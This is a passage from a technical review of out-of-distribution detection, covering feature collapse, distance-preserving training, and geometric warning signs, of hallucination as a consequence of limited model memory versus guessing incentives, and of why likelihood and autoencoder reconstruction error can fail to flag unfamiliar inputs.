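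They also tested DINOv2, a general-purpose image model trained on varied photographs without labels, and didn't fine-tune it. A detector using distances in its representation let through only 0.9% of foreign images, but 79.7% of images from unseen classes within the domain. The representation had the information needed to tell a digit from an X-ray, but not one finding from another. They therefore run two detectors in sequence, first on DINOv2's representation and then on the classifier's. The first stage counts as outside information by the definition used here.

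### Feature collapse

Van Amersfoort and colleagues call it feature collapse when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same representations as familiar ones. Feature collapse can improve accuracy, because a classifier benefits from treating all pictures of a class alike. In the extreme case, known as neural collapse, the network maps all the training images of a class to nearly the same point.

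The effective rank measures how far a set of representations has flattened by estimating how many directions they vary along. It is the exponential of the entropy of the shares of total variance along each principal direction, so if the variance is spread equally over k directions, the effective rank is k. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 2,048-dimensional representations on eight single-domain datasets. In six of them, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. For images of colon tissue, for example, the effective rank was 5.2. The two exceptions were photographs of rocks and of rubbish, whose classes are visually varied. Their effective ranks were about 62 and 13 times the number of classes, respectively.

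Even the collapsed networks often kept information that distinguishes unfamiliar images, but in directions that contribute little to an ordinary distance. The researchers removed the main directions, in which the classes differ, and measured how much of each representation was left. The remainder was larger on average for unfamiliar images in 28 of 30 tests on the six collapsed datasets.

The two-feature example shows how this hurts a detector. Suppose the network outputs x₁ and 0.1·x₂ as separate numbers. All the information is still there, but the ordinary distance from the centre depends mostly on x₁, and its AUROC is only about 0.79. Dividing each number by its standard deviation on familiar data brings the AUROC back to almost 1. The Mahalanobis score rescales in this way, but users often add a constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable. *Beyond the Class Subspace* points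 out that this limits how much the directions with the smallest variance can contribute to the score.

Researchers can also look for collapse by constructing inputs that share a representation. They pick an image and a layer, start from noise or a different image, and adjust the pixels until the activations at that layer match those of the first image. The result is called a model metamer, after the term for lights of different composition that look the same colour. Any detector that reads only the matched layer gives the two inputs the same score, apart from differences caused by the small remaining mismatch.

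In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues constructed images with visibly different content to which a classifier assigned identical probabilities across all 1,000 classes. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues found that people mostly couldn't recognise metamers matched at a network's late layers. These inputs show that a network ignores differences people consider important. They don't show how often such inputs occur naturally, because researchers had to search for them.

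### Training the network to preserve distances

If collapse is the problem, one remedy is to train the network so that different inputs stay apart. Van Amersfoort and colleagues did this with a classifier called DUQ. It gives each class a central point, assigns an input to the nearest centre and uses the distance to that centre as its uncertainty. They added a gradient penalty to the training loss:

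λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ K_c‖² − 1)²

Here K_c measures how close the representation of x is to the centre of class c, ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the size of the gradient towards 1, which discourages gradients near zero, where small changes to the input have little effect on the total closeness. In a two-dimensional test, a one-sided version that penalised only gradients above 1 didn't help.

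They trained DUQ on CIFAR-10 and tested whether it could detect photographs of house numbers:

| | Without penalty | With penalty (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.861 | 0.927 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| Training time per pass through the data | 27 seconds | 103 seconds |

The penalty lowered accuracy by one percentage point and nearly quadrupled the training time. Training five ordinary networks and averaging their predictions took about as long (105 seconds) and gave a slightly higher AUROC of 0.933, though DUQ was about four times faster than the five networks at making predictions. On a second pair of datasets, clothing against handwritten digits, a weak penalty raised the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.955, but a strong one lowered it to 0.934.

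Van Amersfoort and colleagues admit that they can't fully explain why the penalty works, since a network could satisfy it and still collapse its inputs. In the two-feature example, the function that returns x₁ has a gradient of size 1 everywhere, so a penalty of this form would be zero even though the function ignores x₂.

Spectral normalisation comes closer to a guarantee. It divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, so that a developer can cap the stretching at some number c. On its own, this cap only stops distances from growing. It prevents collapse when combined with a residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output, so that the block computes h(x) = x + g(x). If g stretches distances by at most c, and c is below 1, then for any two inputs

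(1 − c)·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)·‖x − x′‖

so two different inputs can't end up at the same point. The lower bound weakens quickly with depth, however. With c = 0.5, ten blocks could still shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size. The bound also fails at any linear layer with fewer outputs than inputs, because such a layer always maps some different inputs to the same output. The cap has a price as well, since it rules out functions that change steeply, and some tasks need them.

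Both methods also preserve distances between inputs, which are to some extent the wrong thing to preserve. For an image, these distances are differences between pixels. Brightening a whole photograph changes every pixel, while a small ink mark changes only a few, though the ink may matter more for the diagnosis. A network that has to represent irrelevant changes may also separate the classes less well, a trade-off van Amersfoort and colleagues describe.

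*Beyond the Class Subspace* tries a more selective method. During training, an extra output learns to reproduce the part of DINOv2's representation that is unrelated to the classes. After training, the developer discards both DINOv2 and the extra output. The share of foreign images missed fell by an average of 11.6 percentage points with a Mahalanobis detector and 12.9 with a nearest-neighbour detector. The effective rank for colon tissue rose from 5.2 to 12.1. Such a detector uses only information from inside the network when it runs, but the network first needed another model to supply the missing distinctions.

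### Reading an earlier layer

A detector can read earlier layers, which have had less opportunity to discard information. In the ruler experiment, the score that detected rulers best used an early layer. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues summarise other work on the "tunnel effect", in which the accuracy of probes on new classes dropped across layers as the rank of the representations fell. Residual connections also help preserve information by carrying a block's input forward, so the network loses that input only if the block cancels it or a later layer drops it.

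The data processing inequality limits what a detector can learn from a particular layer. It never proves that a network's blind spots are undetectable from the inside, because the input also counts as inside information and contains everything the network was given.

But a detector that has all the information still needs a rule for which differences to report. Suppose x₂ is one of 10,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a detector measures the total distance from the average input. Even if x₂ shifts by ten standard deviations, the detector's AUROC is only about 0.69, because random variation in the other 9,999 features obscures the shift. If the network had discarded those features and kept x₂, detection would be nearly perfect. Mondal and colleagues similarly explain that detectors usually read a network's features instead of raw data because the network has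 already removed much of the variation that would cause false alarms.

Compression can help or ruin a detector, depending on which features it removes. No compressed representation is safe for every purpose. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* cites a theorem by Federici and colleagues that whenever one representation keeps less information about the input than another, there is some label that the fuller one helps to predict and the smaller one doesn't. Something therefore has to guide the choice of what to keep, whether that is labels, a model trained on broader data, or a developer's idea of what might go wrong.

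### Over-compression as a warning sign

If training discards too much information, it may be possible to detect this before the network receives any unfamiliar input. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues looked for signs of this using only familiar data.

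They treated each class's representations as a cloud of points and measured the cloud's shape. A simple measure of a cloud's dimension is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. A cloud with equal variance in ten directions has a ratio of 10, while one with 90% of its variance in one direction and 10% in another has a ratio of about 1.2. Their preferred measure, effective dimension, gives extra weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. A second measure, utility, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a class's points are squeezed together more than the separation requires.

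They trained several types of network on CIFAR-10 with many different settings. All of them reached at least 88% accuracy on familiar test images. To see how much each network had kept about other things, they froze it and trained a linear probe on its representations to recognise the classes of a different dataset. Networks whose class clouds had a lower dimension did worse. Across five network designs, the slides that Chou and colleagues presented at ICLR give correlations between effective dimension and probe accuracy of 0.68 to 0.95, compared with 0.12 to 0.76 for accuracy on familiar images. (One sentence on the slides has the direction backwards and links failure to a larger dimension.)

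Next, they took 20 published designs, each with an older version and a newer one that was more accurate on ImageNet, a large photo dataset. In their table, the two measures favoured one version in 14 of the 20 pairs, usually the older one. Across nine new datasets, the favoured version did better in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. They contrast this with 37% for choosing the version more accurate on ImageNet, but that figure seems to cover all 20 pairs, since it equals 67 out of 180. On the same 14 pairs, their table gives 40 out of 126, or 32%, so the geometric measures have a larger advantage when both methods are compared on the same pairs.

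The evidence is narrower than the totals make it look, because eight of the 14 pairs belong to one family of designs, RegNet. The measures were right in 58 of 72 comparisons for RegNet, but in only 12 of 27 for the three vision transformers, a newer type of network. More dimensions don't always mean better generalisation, since untrained networks have very high-dimensional representations but generalise badly.

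These measures score a whole network, so they can't identify which inputs it will fail on. They also seem to be predictive only for new classes. When Chou and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on noisy, pixelated or brightened versions of familiar images, the link with dimension disappeared, and the best predictor was ordinary accuracy on familiar test images.

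## Why limited memory produces confident errors about unseen facts

A language model can represent a false claim in full detail and still fail to classify it as false, because its weights hold too little information about the true claims it trained on. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, by Anxin Guo and Jingwei Li, works out how best to use a memory that is too small. Under the usual training loss, the best model recalls every fact but gives some false claims exactly the same confidence as the facts. These confident, plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations.

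### Bloom filters and membership testing

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem since 1970, when Burton Howard Bloom devised the Bloom filter, a compact way to check whether an item is on a list. The filter starts as a row of bits, all 0. To add an item, the program applies several hash functions, each of which turns the item into a seemingly random position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an item, the program checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, the item was never added. If all are 1, the item is probably on the list, but other items may have set those bits by coincidence.

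The filter therefore produces false positives but no false negatives. For a false-positive rate of 1%, it needs about 9.6 bits per item, however long the items are. It can't detect its own mistakes, because an item it accepts by coincidence has all its bits set to 1, just as a listed item does.

Guo and Li treat a language model as a membership tester of this sort:

- There is a universe of u plausible claims. A random n of them are facts, and the rest are non-facts.
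- Training turns the list of facts, K, into a memory W, which for a language model is its weights. The memory budget is I(W;K), the number of bits W contains about the list.
- Given a claim, the model returns a score between 0 and 1, its confidence that the claim is on the list.
- μ_K is the distribution of scores over facts, and μ_N is the distribution over non-facts.

For a filter with a false-positive rate of 25%, μ_K puts everything at 1, while μ_N puts 75% at 0 and 25% at 1.

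### How many bits a fact costs

Their main theorem concerns the sparse case, where facts are a vanishing share of all plausible claims. The minimum memory per fact is then the smallest possible value of

KL(μ_K‖μ_N) = Σ μ_K(x) log₂( μ_K(x) / μ_N(x) )

among the score distributions that keep the errors within the required limits. This sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For the filter above it has a single term, log₂(1/0.25), so each fact costs 2 bits.

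A thought experiment shows where the divergence comes from. In a very long catalogue of random tables, each table accepts any given claim with a probability of 25%. To store n facts, we search the catalogue for a table that accepts all of them. A given table does so with probability (1/4)ⁿ, or 2⁻²ⁿ, so the search takes about 2²ⁿ tables, and recording the number of the table we find takes about 2n bits. We did not test the table on non-facts, so it still accepts about 25% of them.

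For graded scores, we draw the tables from μ_N instead. The chance that the n facts in a table have scores distributed like μ_K is then roughly 2^(−n·KL(μ_K‖μ_N)), which gives the general formula. Guo and Li use a catalogue much like this one to prove that the minimum is achievable. They prove that nothing can do better with the data processing inequality, which applies because the scores depend on the list only through W.

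### What the best model does with too little memory

A language model can express doubt, whereas a Bloom filter has to answer yes or no. Even so, Guo and Li prove that a model with too little memory doesn't minimize the ordinary prediction loss by being moderately confident about claims it can't classify as fact or non-fact. This loss is −log₂ x for a fact with score x and −log₂(1 − x) for a non-fact.

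Let ε_K and ε_N be the average losses allowed on facts and non-facts, in bits. Unless the limits are so loose that one score for every claim would satisfy both, there is exactly one optimal pair of distributions:

- Every fact gets the same score, x* = 2^(−ε_K).
- A fraction q* of the non-facts also gets x*, and all other non-facts get 0. The fraction is q* = ε_N / −log₂(1 − x*).
- The memory needed is log₂(1/q*) bits per fact.

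With 2 bits per fact, q* is 0.25. The shared score x* depends on how training weighs the two kinds of error. If the average losses on facts and non-facts count equally, it is 1/(1 + q*), or 80%. The table compares this with two other strategies, on a test in which half the claims are facts:

| Strategy | Scores for facts | Scores for non-facts | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use no memory | 50% | 50% | 1 bit |
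| 2 bits per fact, forget half the facts | 97% for half, 34% for half | 97% for 1.6%, 34% for the rest | 0.74 bits |
| 2 bits per fact, keep every fact | 80% | 80% for 25%, 0 for the rest | 0.45 bits |

Forgetting increases the loss because the model can't distinguish a forgotten fact from any other unknown claim. Giving a fact a score of 0 would make the loss infinite, so the model has to give unknown claims scores above 0, which adds loss on nearly every non-fact. If it never forgets a fact, it can safely give 0 to the 75% of non-facts that its memory rules out.

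The 80% score is calibrated on this test, because four in five of the claims that receive it are facts. It stops being calibrated when facts are rarer. With ten bits per fact, q* is about 0.001 and the shared score rises to 99.9%. If a user presents 1,000 facts and a million non-facts, the model gives that score to all 1,000 facts and to about 977 non-facts, so about half of the claims it accepts are false.

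The sparse formula is slightly inaccurate for this example because facts are about as rare as false acceptances. An accept-or-reject tester needs 9.4 bits per fact to achieve that error rate, according to the exact calculation. With a full ten bits, about a third of the accepted claims would be false. With a billion non-facts, the correction to the formula is negligible and 99.9% of the accepted claims are false.

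AUROC, the usual measure of a detector, barely reflects the problem. The optimal score has an AUROC of 1 − q*/2, which is 0.9995 for ten bits. Among the accepted claims alone, its AUROC is exactly 0.5 because they all have the same score.

The theorem fixes the overall rate of false acceptances, but they needn't be spread evenly. Suppose a model stores the birthdays of the people in its training data, with ten bits for each person. Picking out one day in 365 takes 8.5 bits. That leaves 1.5 bits per person to record whose birthdays are stored, and a filter of that size accepts about 36% of unfamiliar names as known. Such a model would be right about everyone in its training data and would confidently give a birthday, almost always the wrong one, for about a third of everyone else.

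### What a detector can do with the same memory

If the scores have the optimal form, a stricter threshold can't remove these errors without also rejecting all the facts, because the facts and the hallucinations have the same score, x*.

A second theorem covers any rule that ends in accepting or rejecting a claim. Now let ε_K be the share of facts it rejects and ε_N the share of non-facts it accepts. The minimum memory per fact, again when facts are sparse, is

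(1 − ε_K) log₂( (1 − ε_K) / ε_N ) + ε_K log₂( ε_K / (1 − ε_N) )

Solving this for ε_N gives the lowest achievable rate of false acceptance:

| Facts rejected | Non-facts accepted, 2 bits per fact | Non-facts accepted, 10 bits per fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 15% | 1 in 3,200 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1 in 4.2 million |

A model that may forget half of its facts can avoid most hallucinations, but only if it stores the facts with that aim. Filtering claims by score after training can't achieve this if training has given all the accepted claims the same score. With 2 bits per fact and every fact scored at 80%, the model can reject half the facts only by rejecting accepted claims at random, which still lets through 12.5% of the non-facts.

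The limit applies to any decision rule, including the calibrated probabilities, raw logits and multi-stage verification chains that Guo and Li list. A model that checks its own answer, or is sampled a hundred times, still relies on the same weights. Once the model is making full use of its memory, none of these methods can reduce false acceptances without causing it to forget more facts.

That last condition matters a lot for self-detection, because a model's stated confidence may fall well short of the limit, and a probe or a second pass could then improve on it. Experiments are needed to measure how much unused information real language models have, for instance in features that respond to names they have learned.

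A detector can also add memory of its own. Suppose one memory stores 2 bits per fact, a second stores 3, and they make mistakes independently. Each accepts every fact, but only 1 non-fact in 32 passes both, the same rate as for one model with 5 bits per fact. If the second memory makes the same mistakes as the first, it adds nothing. Retrieved documents also act as added memory.

Training a probe on labelled facts adds very few new bits. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has about 4,096 weights. At 2 bits per weight, it could store about 8,192 bits, or 0.008 bits per fact for a million facts. That would reduce false acceptances by about 0.6%. So if a small probe catches a large share of a model's false claims about many unrelated facts, most of the information it uses must already have been in the model.

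### Small transformers and a fine-tuned language model

Guo and Li tested the predicted shape by training two-layer transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to recognise 15,145 "facts", each a random string of 15 letters. The networks had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters. Each training step used all the facts and an equal number of new random strings as non-facts. The loss weighted facts between a quarter and eight times as heavily as non-facts.

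Most non-facts scored near 0, but some had confidence scores high enough to overlap with those of the facts. The overlap was clearest when the facts' scores clustered around a single value. When facts had a low weight, both score distributions spread out. The theorem doesn't predict this, and Guo and Li attribute it to the limits of the architecture. The divergence between the two distributions was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the losses the networks reached.

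Only the size of that gap is informative, because no network can have a divergence below the minimum for the same losses, apart from the effect of sorting scores into 50 bins. The divergence is also calculated from the scores, and the weights may contain information about the facts that the scores don't show. The experiment supports the claim that training finds nearly the predicted distributions, but it doesn't rule out that a better detector would find more in the weights.

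The second experiment used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones, to fine-tune Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with 2 billion parameters. The 10,000 facts were random 13-digit numbers in some runs and real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, in others. Over twelve runs, the divergence was 14–22% above the minimum, with no visible difference between the two kinds of number. In one ISBN run, the divergence was 3.44 bits per fact. Even an optimal memory of that size would give about 9% of non-facts the same confidence as the facts.

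Guo and Li conclude that pretraining speeds up learning but doesn't shift the trade-off. The design of the test partly explains this result for the ISBNs. The false ISBNs had real four-digit prefixes and valid check digits, so the most obvious patterns a pretrained model might know were useless for telling them from the true ones.

The runs also show that a model's usable memory can fall far below its nominal size. The transformers trained from scratch stored about 2 bits per parameter, in line with earlier capacity estimates, but the LoRA runs stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per added weight. The amount stored also depends on how training weighs errors. In one pair of small transformers, raising the weight on facts from 1 to 4 increased false acceptances and reduced the information stored, as measured by the divergence, from 1.81 to 1.58 bits per fact.

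### Where the theorem applies

The theorem concerns facts with no pattern. A model can recognise every even number without storing any of them, and rules of spelling or grammar likewise take almost no memory per sentence. Birthdays, phone numbers and ISBNs are closer to random. Many real facts lie in between, as when a surname hints at a nationality, and the theorem doesn't quantify the memory they need.

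It also assumes a closed world, in which every claim outside the training list counts as false. This makes the task easier than it is in real life, because the model never has to judge whether an unlisted claim might be true. The remaining errors therefore can't come from missing data or noise in the training text.

Facts also have to be rare among plausible claims. Guo and Li varied the share of facts in further runs. The measured divergence was 12–20% above the minimum at shares of 0.3% and 3%, but 40–45% above it at 30%. (Their appendix also gives 0.3% as the share in the main experiment, but 15,145 strings out of 26¹⁵ is a share of about 10⁻¹⁷.) They attribute the wider gap to changes in how training proceeds. The measure also fails at a share of 30%, where 2.94 bits per fact are enough to store the whole list without error, yet the divergence in one run was 3.86.

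By the same calculation, the paper's claim that there is no "hallucination-free" regime holds only as the universe grows to infinity. In a finite universe with sparse facts, perfect storage takes about log₂(u/n) + 1.44 bits per fact. This is 31 bits for 10,000 random 13-digit numbers, about nine times what the ISBN run just mentioned achieved, and 58 bits for the 15-letter strings. These amounts are finite, but training puts little pressure on the network to reach them, because eliminating the last false acceptances would barely lower the average loss.

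The theorem says that scores must approach the predicted form only as memory use approaches the minimum, and it doesn't show that language models in use are close to optimal. Guo and Li's models also learned from explicit lists of non-facts, whereas a language model mostly learns to continue text and rarely sees a false claim labelled false.

### Errors from guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a better-known explanation that doesn't involve memory limits. They attribute these errors to guesses about facts that the training data doesn't settle, and to tests that reward guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a 600-billion-parameter model, for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if the model knew it. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

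The first part of their argument shows that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. They set up a test called Is-It-Valid, in which half the items are valid training examples and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test: it counts an item as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

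error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid items. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is about 1/364, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to the items the model counts as valid. The paper argues that pretraining makes δ small. When both terms are small, a model that misjudges 10% of the test items gets about 20% of what it generates wrong.

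This gives a simple estimate of the error rate for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose a training set mentions 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of the people appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate, a classic result in statistics, gives about a 20% chance that the next birthday from the same source belongs to someone who isn't in the set. A model that imitates the source must talk about such people about as often, and it has to make up their dates, so its error rate on birthdays should be at least 20%. By contrast, recurring regularities such as grammar don't force errors, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

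These bounds apply to models that imitate their training data well. A model that always outputs "I don't know" never makes a false claim, but it is useless as a model of language. The second part of the argument is about why later training doesn't teach models to abstain when they should. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring a point, while abstaining has none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the 2025 paper, Vempala proposes deducting points for errors. With a 3-point penalty, for example, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

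The two accounts count different outputs as errors. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in the framework Kalai and Vempala introduced in 2024, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A model's correct guess of a stranger's birthday can count as a fact in that framework, but it is a false acceptance in Guo and Li's closed world.

Both accounts predict more errors on rare facts, so such errors don't favour either one. A better test keeps the number of exposures fixed and varies model size. Guo and Li cite an experiment of this kind by Pan and colleagues, who trained models on 400,000 invented profiles. On people who appeared only four times, a model with about 253 million parameters answered correctly about 40% of the time, while one with 7.2 million made up almost everything. All of these people were in the training data, so the difference can't be due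 to missing facts. Limited memory can explain it, although larger models may also learn more from each exposure. The small model also invented answers instead of leaving gaps, but this is weaker evidence because a model trained to write profiles may never have learned to decline.

The accounts also differ on how much abstention can achieve. Changing the grading can make abstaining score better than guessing, but the model still has to determine when to abstain. For patternless facts, that is itself a membership test, which uses memory. The model with 2 bits per fact, for example, gives 80% confidence to every fact and to a quarter of the non-facts. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, it would still answer in all these cases, because 80% is above the 75% threshold. A penalty of 5 points raises the threshold to 83%, and the model would then abstain on everything, including every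 fact it had learned.

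## Whether reconstruction error and likelihood single out unfamiliar inputs

Photographs and ordinary prose, unlike random strings, have patterns, and a network compresses them by learning which patterns are common in its training data. Those patterns fit other kinds of data less well, so the network should compress unfamiliar inputs badly.

This intuition suggests scoring an input by its code length, −log₂ p(x), or by its reconstruction error, the difference between the input and the copy that a lossy compressor rebuilds. Neither score needs labels or examples of unfamiliar data. A detector would flag inputs with high scores, which works only if unfamiliar inputs score higher than familiar ones.

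### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

Christopher Bishop suggested something like the code-length test in 1994. A classifier would decline to answer whenever a separate model of the training inputs gave a new input a low likelihood, meaning a low probability or, for continuous data, a low probability density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried this with Glow, an invertible network that turns an image into a vector resembling Gaussian noise and can therefore calculate the image's exact density. They measured code length in bits per dimension, the average number of bits for each colour value in the image:

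| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles encoded images of house numbers in fewer bits than new photographs of animals and vehicles. Each image has 3,072 colour values. A house number took about 7,300 bits, about 3,300 fewer than one of the new photographs. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few odd images didn't cause the difference. Stopping the training early didn't prevent it.

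Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, behaved the same way. The effect is not symmetric, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than images of house numbers.

Part of the original intuition survives. The house numbers took 0.332 bits per dimension more under the CIFAR-10 model than under the model trained on house numbers, so the wrong training data did make compression worse. But the average code length also includes the entropy of the data:

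average code length = entropy of the data + KL(data‖model)

The second term is the penalty for using the wrong model. House numbers are simpler than photographs of animals, so their entropy is lower, and this difference was larger than the penalty. A detector that uses code length measures only the sum of the two terms. Language models have the same weakness. Once a page has repeated one word many times, further repetitions take very few bits to encode, however odd the page is.

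### The same reversal in a Gaussian model

Even without a neural network, a model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to familiar data. Suppose each input is a list of 100 independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and a model has learned this distribution perfectly. Its log-likelihood for an input is a constant minus half the sum of the squared numbers. That sum averages 100 for familiar data and 25 for unfamiliar data with variance 0.25, so the average contributions to the log-likelihood are −50 and −12.5. The unfamiliar data therefore have an average log-likelihood 37.5 nats higher (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and take about 54 fewer bits to encode. Their lower entropy raises the average log-likelihood by 69.3 nats, while the mismatch between the model and the data lowers it by only 31.8 nats.

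The code lengths of the two groups hardly overlap, but the unfamiliar inputs have shorter codes, so code length has an AUROC of almost exactly 0. Reversing the score would fix this case but fail on data with a variance of 4, which take 150 nats more to encode than the familiar data.

Real images behave in a similar way. For a restricted version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues trace the difference in likelihood to the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's log-density. Glow's log-likelihood includes a term for how much the network expands the space around an image, and this term seemed to cause the house numbers' high scores. To test this, they made the expansion constant for all images in the restricted version, but house numbers still scored higher.

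### Competing explanations and corrections

One explanation is that a model rarely produces its most likely inputs. In the Gaussian example, the most likely input is a list of 100 zeros. Yet the sum of squares is between 60 and 140 in about 99% of samples, and it falls below 25 in fewer than one in ten trillion. Inputs with ordinary code lengths form the typical set. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues proposed testing whether a code length is unusually short or unusually long. In the example, this test flags data with a variance of 0.25 or 4. It misses an input of one 10 and 99 zeros, because the squares add up to 100.

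Another correction is to compare two code lengths. Jie Ren and colleagues (2019) trained a background model on corrupted copies of the data and used the ratio of the two models' likelihoods, so that features common to both would cancel out. Joan Serrà and colleagues took the image's code length under the model and subtracted its file size under a general image compressor such as PNG. A plain grey square may take few bits under a model of photographs, but it also takes very few as a PNG, so its low code length no longer makes it look familiar.

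A ratio depends on the choice of background model. If the background model in the Gaussian example has a variance of 0.25, the log-ratio averages 80.7 on familiar data and −31.8 on data that match the background, which separates the two very well. But data with a variance of 4 average 530.7, so they look more familiar than the training data.

Hamidreza Kamkari and colleagues (2024) explain the paradox geometrically. A model can give a region a high density but almost no total probability if the region is thin enough. For example, a model might spread 99.9% of its probability over a square with sides of length 1, and the remaining 0.1% over a strip of the same length but only 0.0001 wide. The density in the strip is then 10, about ten times that in the square, although only one sample in 1,000 comes from the strip. Simple images can lie in such thin regions, where the model's samples vary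 in few directions. Kamkari and colleagues therefore estimate the number of these directions, called the local dimension, and treat a high likelihood with a low local dimension as a warning.

These corrections mostly keep the model's density and change how the detector uses it. Lily Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that the density itself is wrong. If the true source of CIFAR-10 images never produces a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero and an infinite code length.

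A calculation from Glow's figures shows how small the mistake can be. If a perfect model of CIFAR-10 were mixed with the model trained on house numbers, and the second model had a weight of 2⁻¹⁰²⁰, the mixture would encode house numbers in about 7,300 bits, as Glow did. It would practically never generate a house number, and its average code length on CIFAR-10 would rise by less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ bits. Training therefore puts no pressure on a model to remove the mistake. The typicality and misestimation accounts can both be right, since an error too small to affect the model's samples can still reverse a ranking by likelihood.

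Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh (2021) argue that even a perfect density wouldn't solve the problem, because density depends on how one describes the data. Suppose lesion diameters are spread evenly between 0 and 1 centimetre, so that diameters of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. If we instead describe each lesion by the square of its diameter, the density becomes 1 divided by twice the diameter, which is 5 for the small lesion and about 0.56 for the large one. The small lesion now seems nine times as likely, although the new description contains the same information. A different description would favour the large lesion.

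A ratio of two densities avoids this problem because relabelling multiplies both by the same factor. Relabelling also doesn't change the probabilities of discrete items such as tokens. For continuous data, a low density alone can't establish that an input is anomalous without someone first choosing a description or an alternative distribution.

### Autoencoders that rebuild what they never saw

An autoencoder is a network whose encoder compresses an input to a short code and whose decoder rebuilds the input from that code. Engineers use the reconstruction error, the difference between the input and the rebuilt version, to look for faulty products, network intrusions and medical abnormalities. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that this error can be zero arbitrarily far from the training data.

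In the simplest case, each input is a pair of numbers, and the two numbers are equal in every familiar input, such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). An autoencoder can encode such a pair as its average and decode it by writing the average twice. It then reconstructs (1000, 1000) perfectly but turns (2, 3) into (2.5, 2.5), with a mean squared error of 0.25. Reconstruction error therefore ranks (2, 3) as less familiar than (1000, 1000), even though (2, 3) is much closer to the familiar inputs.

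The general proof is just as short. A linear autoencoder that has found the best solution projects an input onto a few main directions, the columns of a matrix V, and rebuilds x as xVVᵀ. Any input of the form a = cVᵀ comes back unchanged, because VᵀV is the identity matrix and so

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

Reconstruction error measures only how far an input lies from the plane of the main directions. The numbers in c, which give the input's position on the plane, can be arbitrarily large without increasing the error.

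Most modern autoencoders are nonlinear, but many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Beyond the edge of the training data, there may be no more units that switch on or off, in which case the network behaves like a linear one. In small two-dimensional tests, Bouman and Heskes found large areas outside the data where reconstruction was nearly perfect. Networks with sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both extremes, extrapolated less but left a region of low error between two clusters.

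They also trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, compressing each image to two numbers. They then chose a code well away from those of the training images and decoded it. The result resembled none of the three digits, yet the autoencoder rebuilt it with an error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training image. (The paper defines the error as an average over pixels, but pixels between 0 and 1 can't have an average squared error above 1, so these are probably sums. The ratio of about 600 holds either way.)

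This proves that such inputs exist but doesn't show that they are common. Bouman and Heskes had to search for them, and they took the images from the decoder, which makes a low error more likely. The problem wasn't easy to find with some digits or random starting weights, and in some runs the regions of low error disappeared after one pass through the data and came back after the next. Still, a developer can't tell from good results on normal data whether their autoencoder has the problem.

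One remedy is to check the code as well as the error. The code of (1000, 1000) is 1000, far from the familiar range of 1 to 3. But unfamiliar inputs can also have codes between those of two familiar classes. An autoencoder trained on images of 0s and 1s rebuilt a mixture of the two with an error of 0.022, far below its lowest error on a training image, 1.61.

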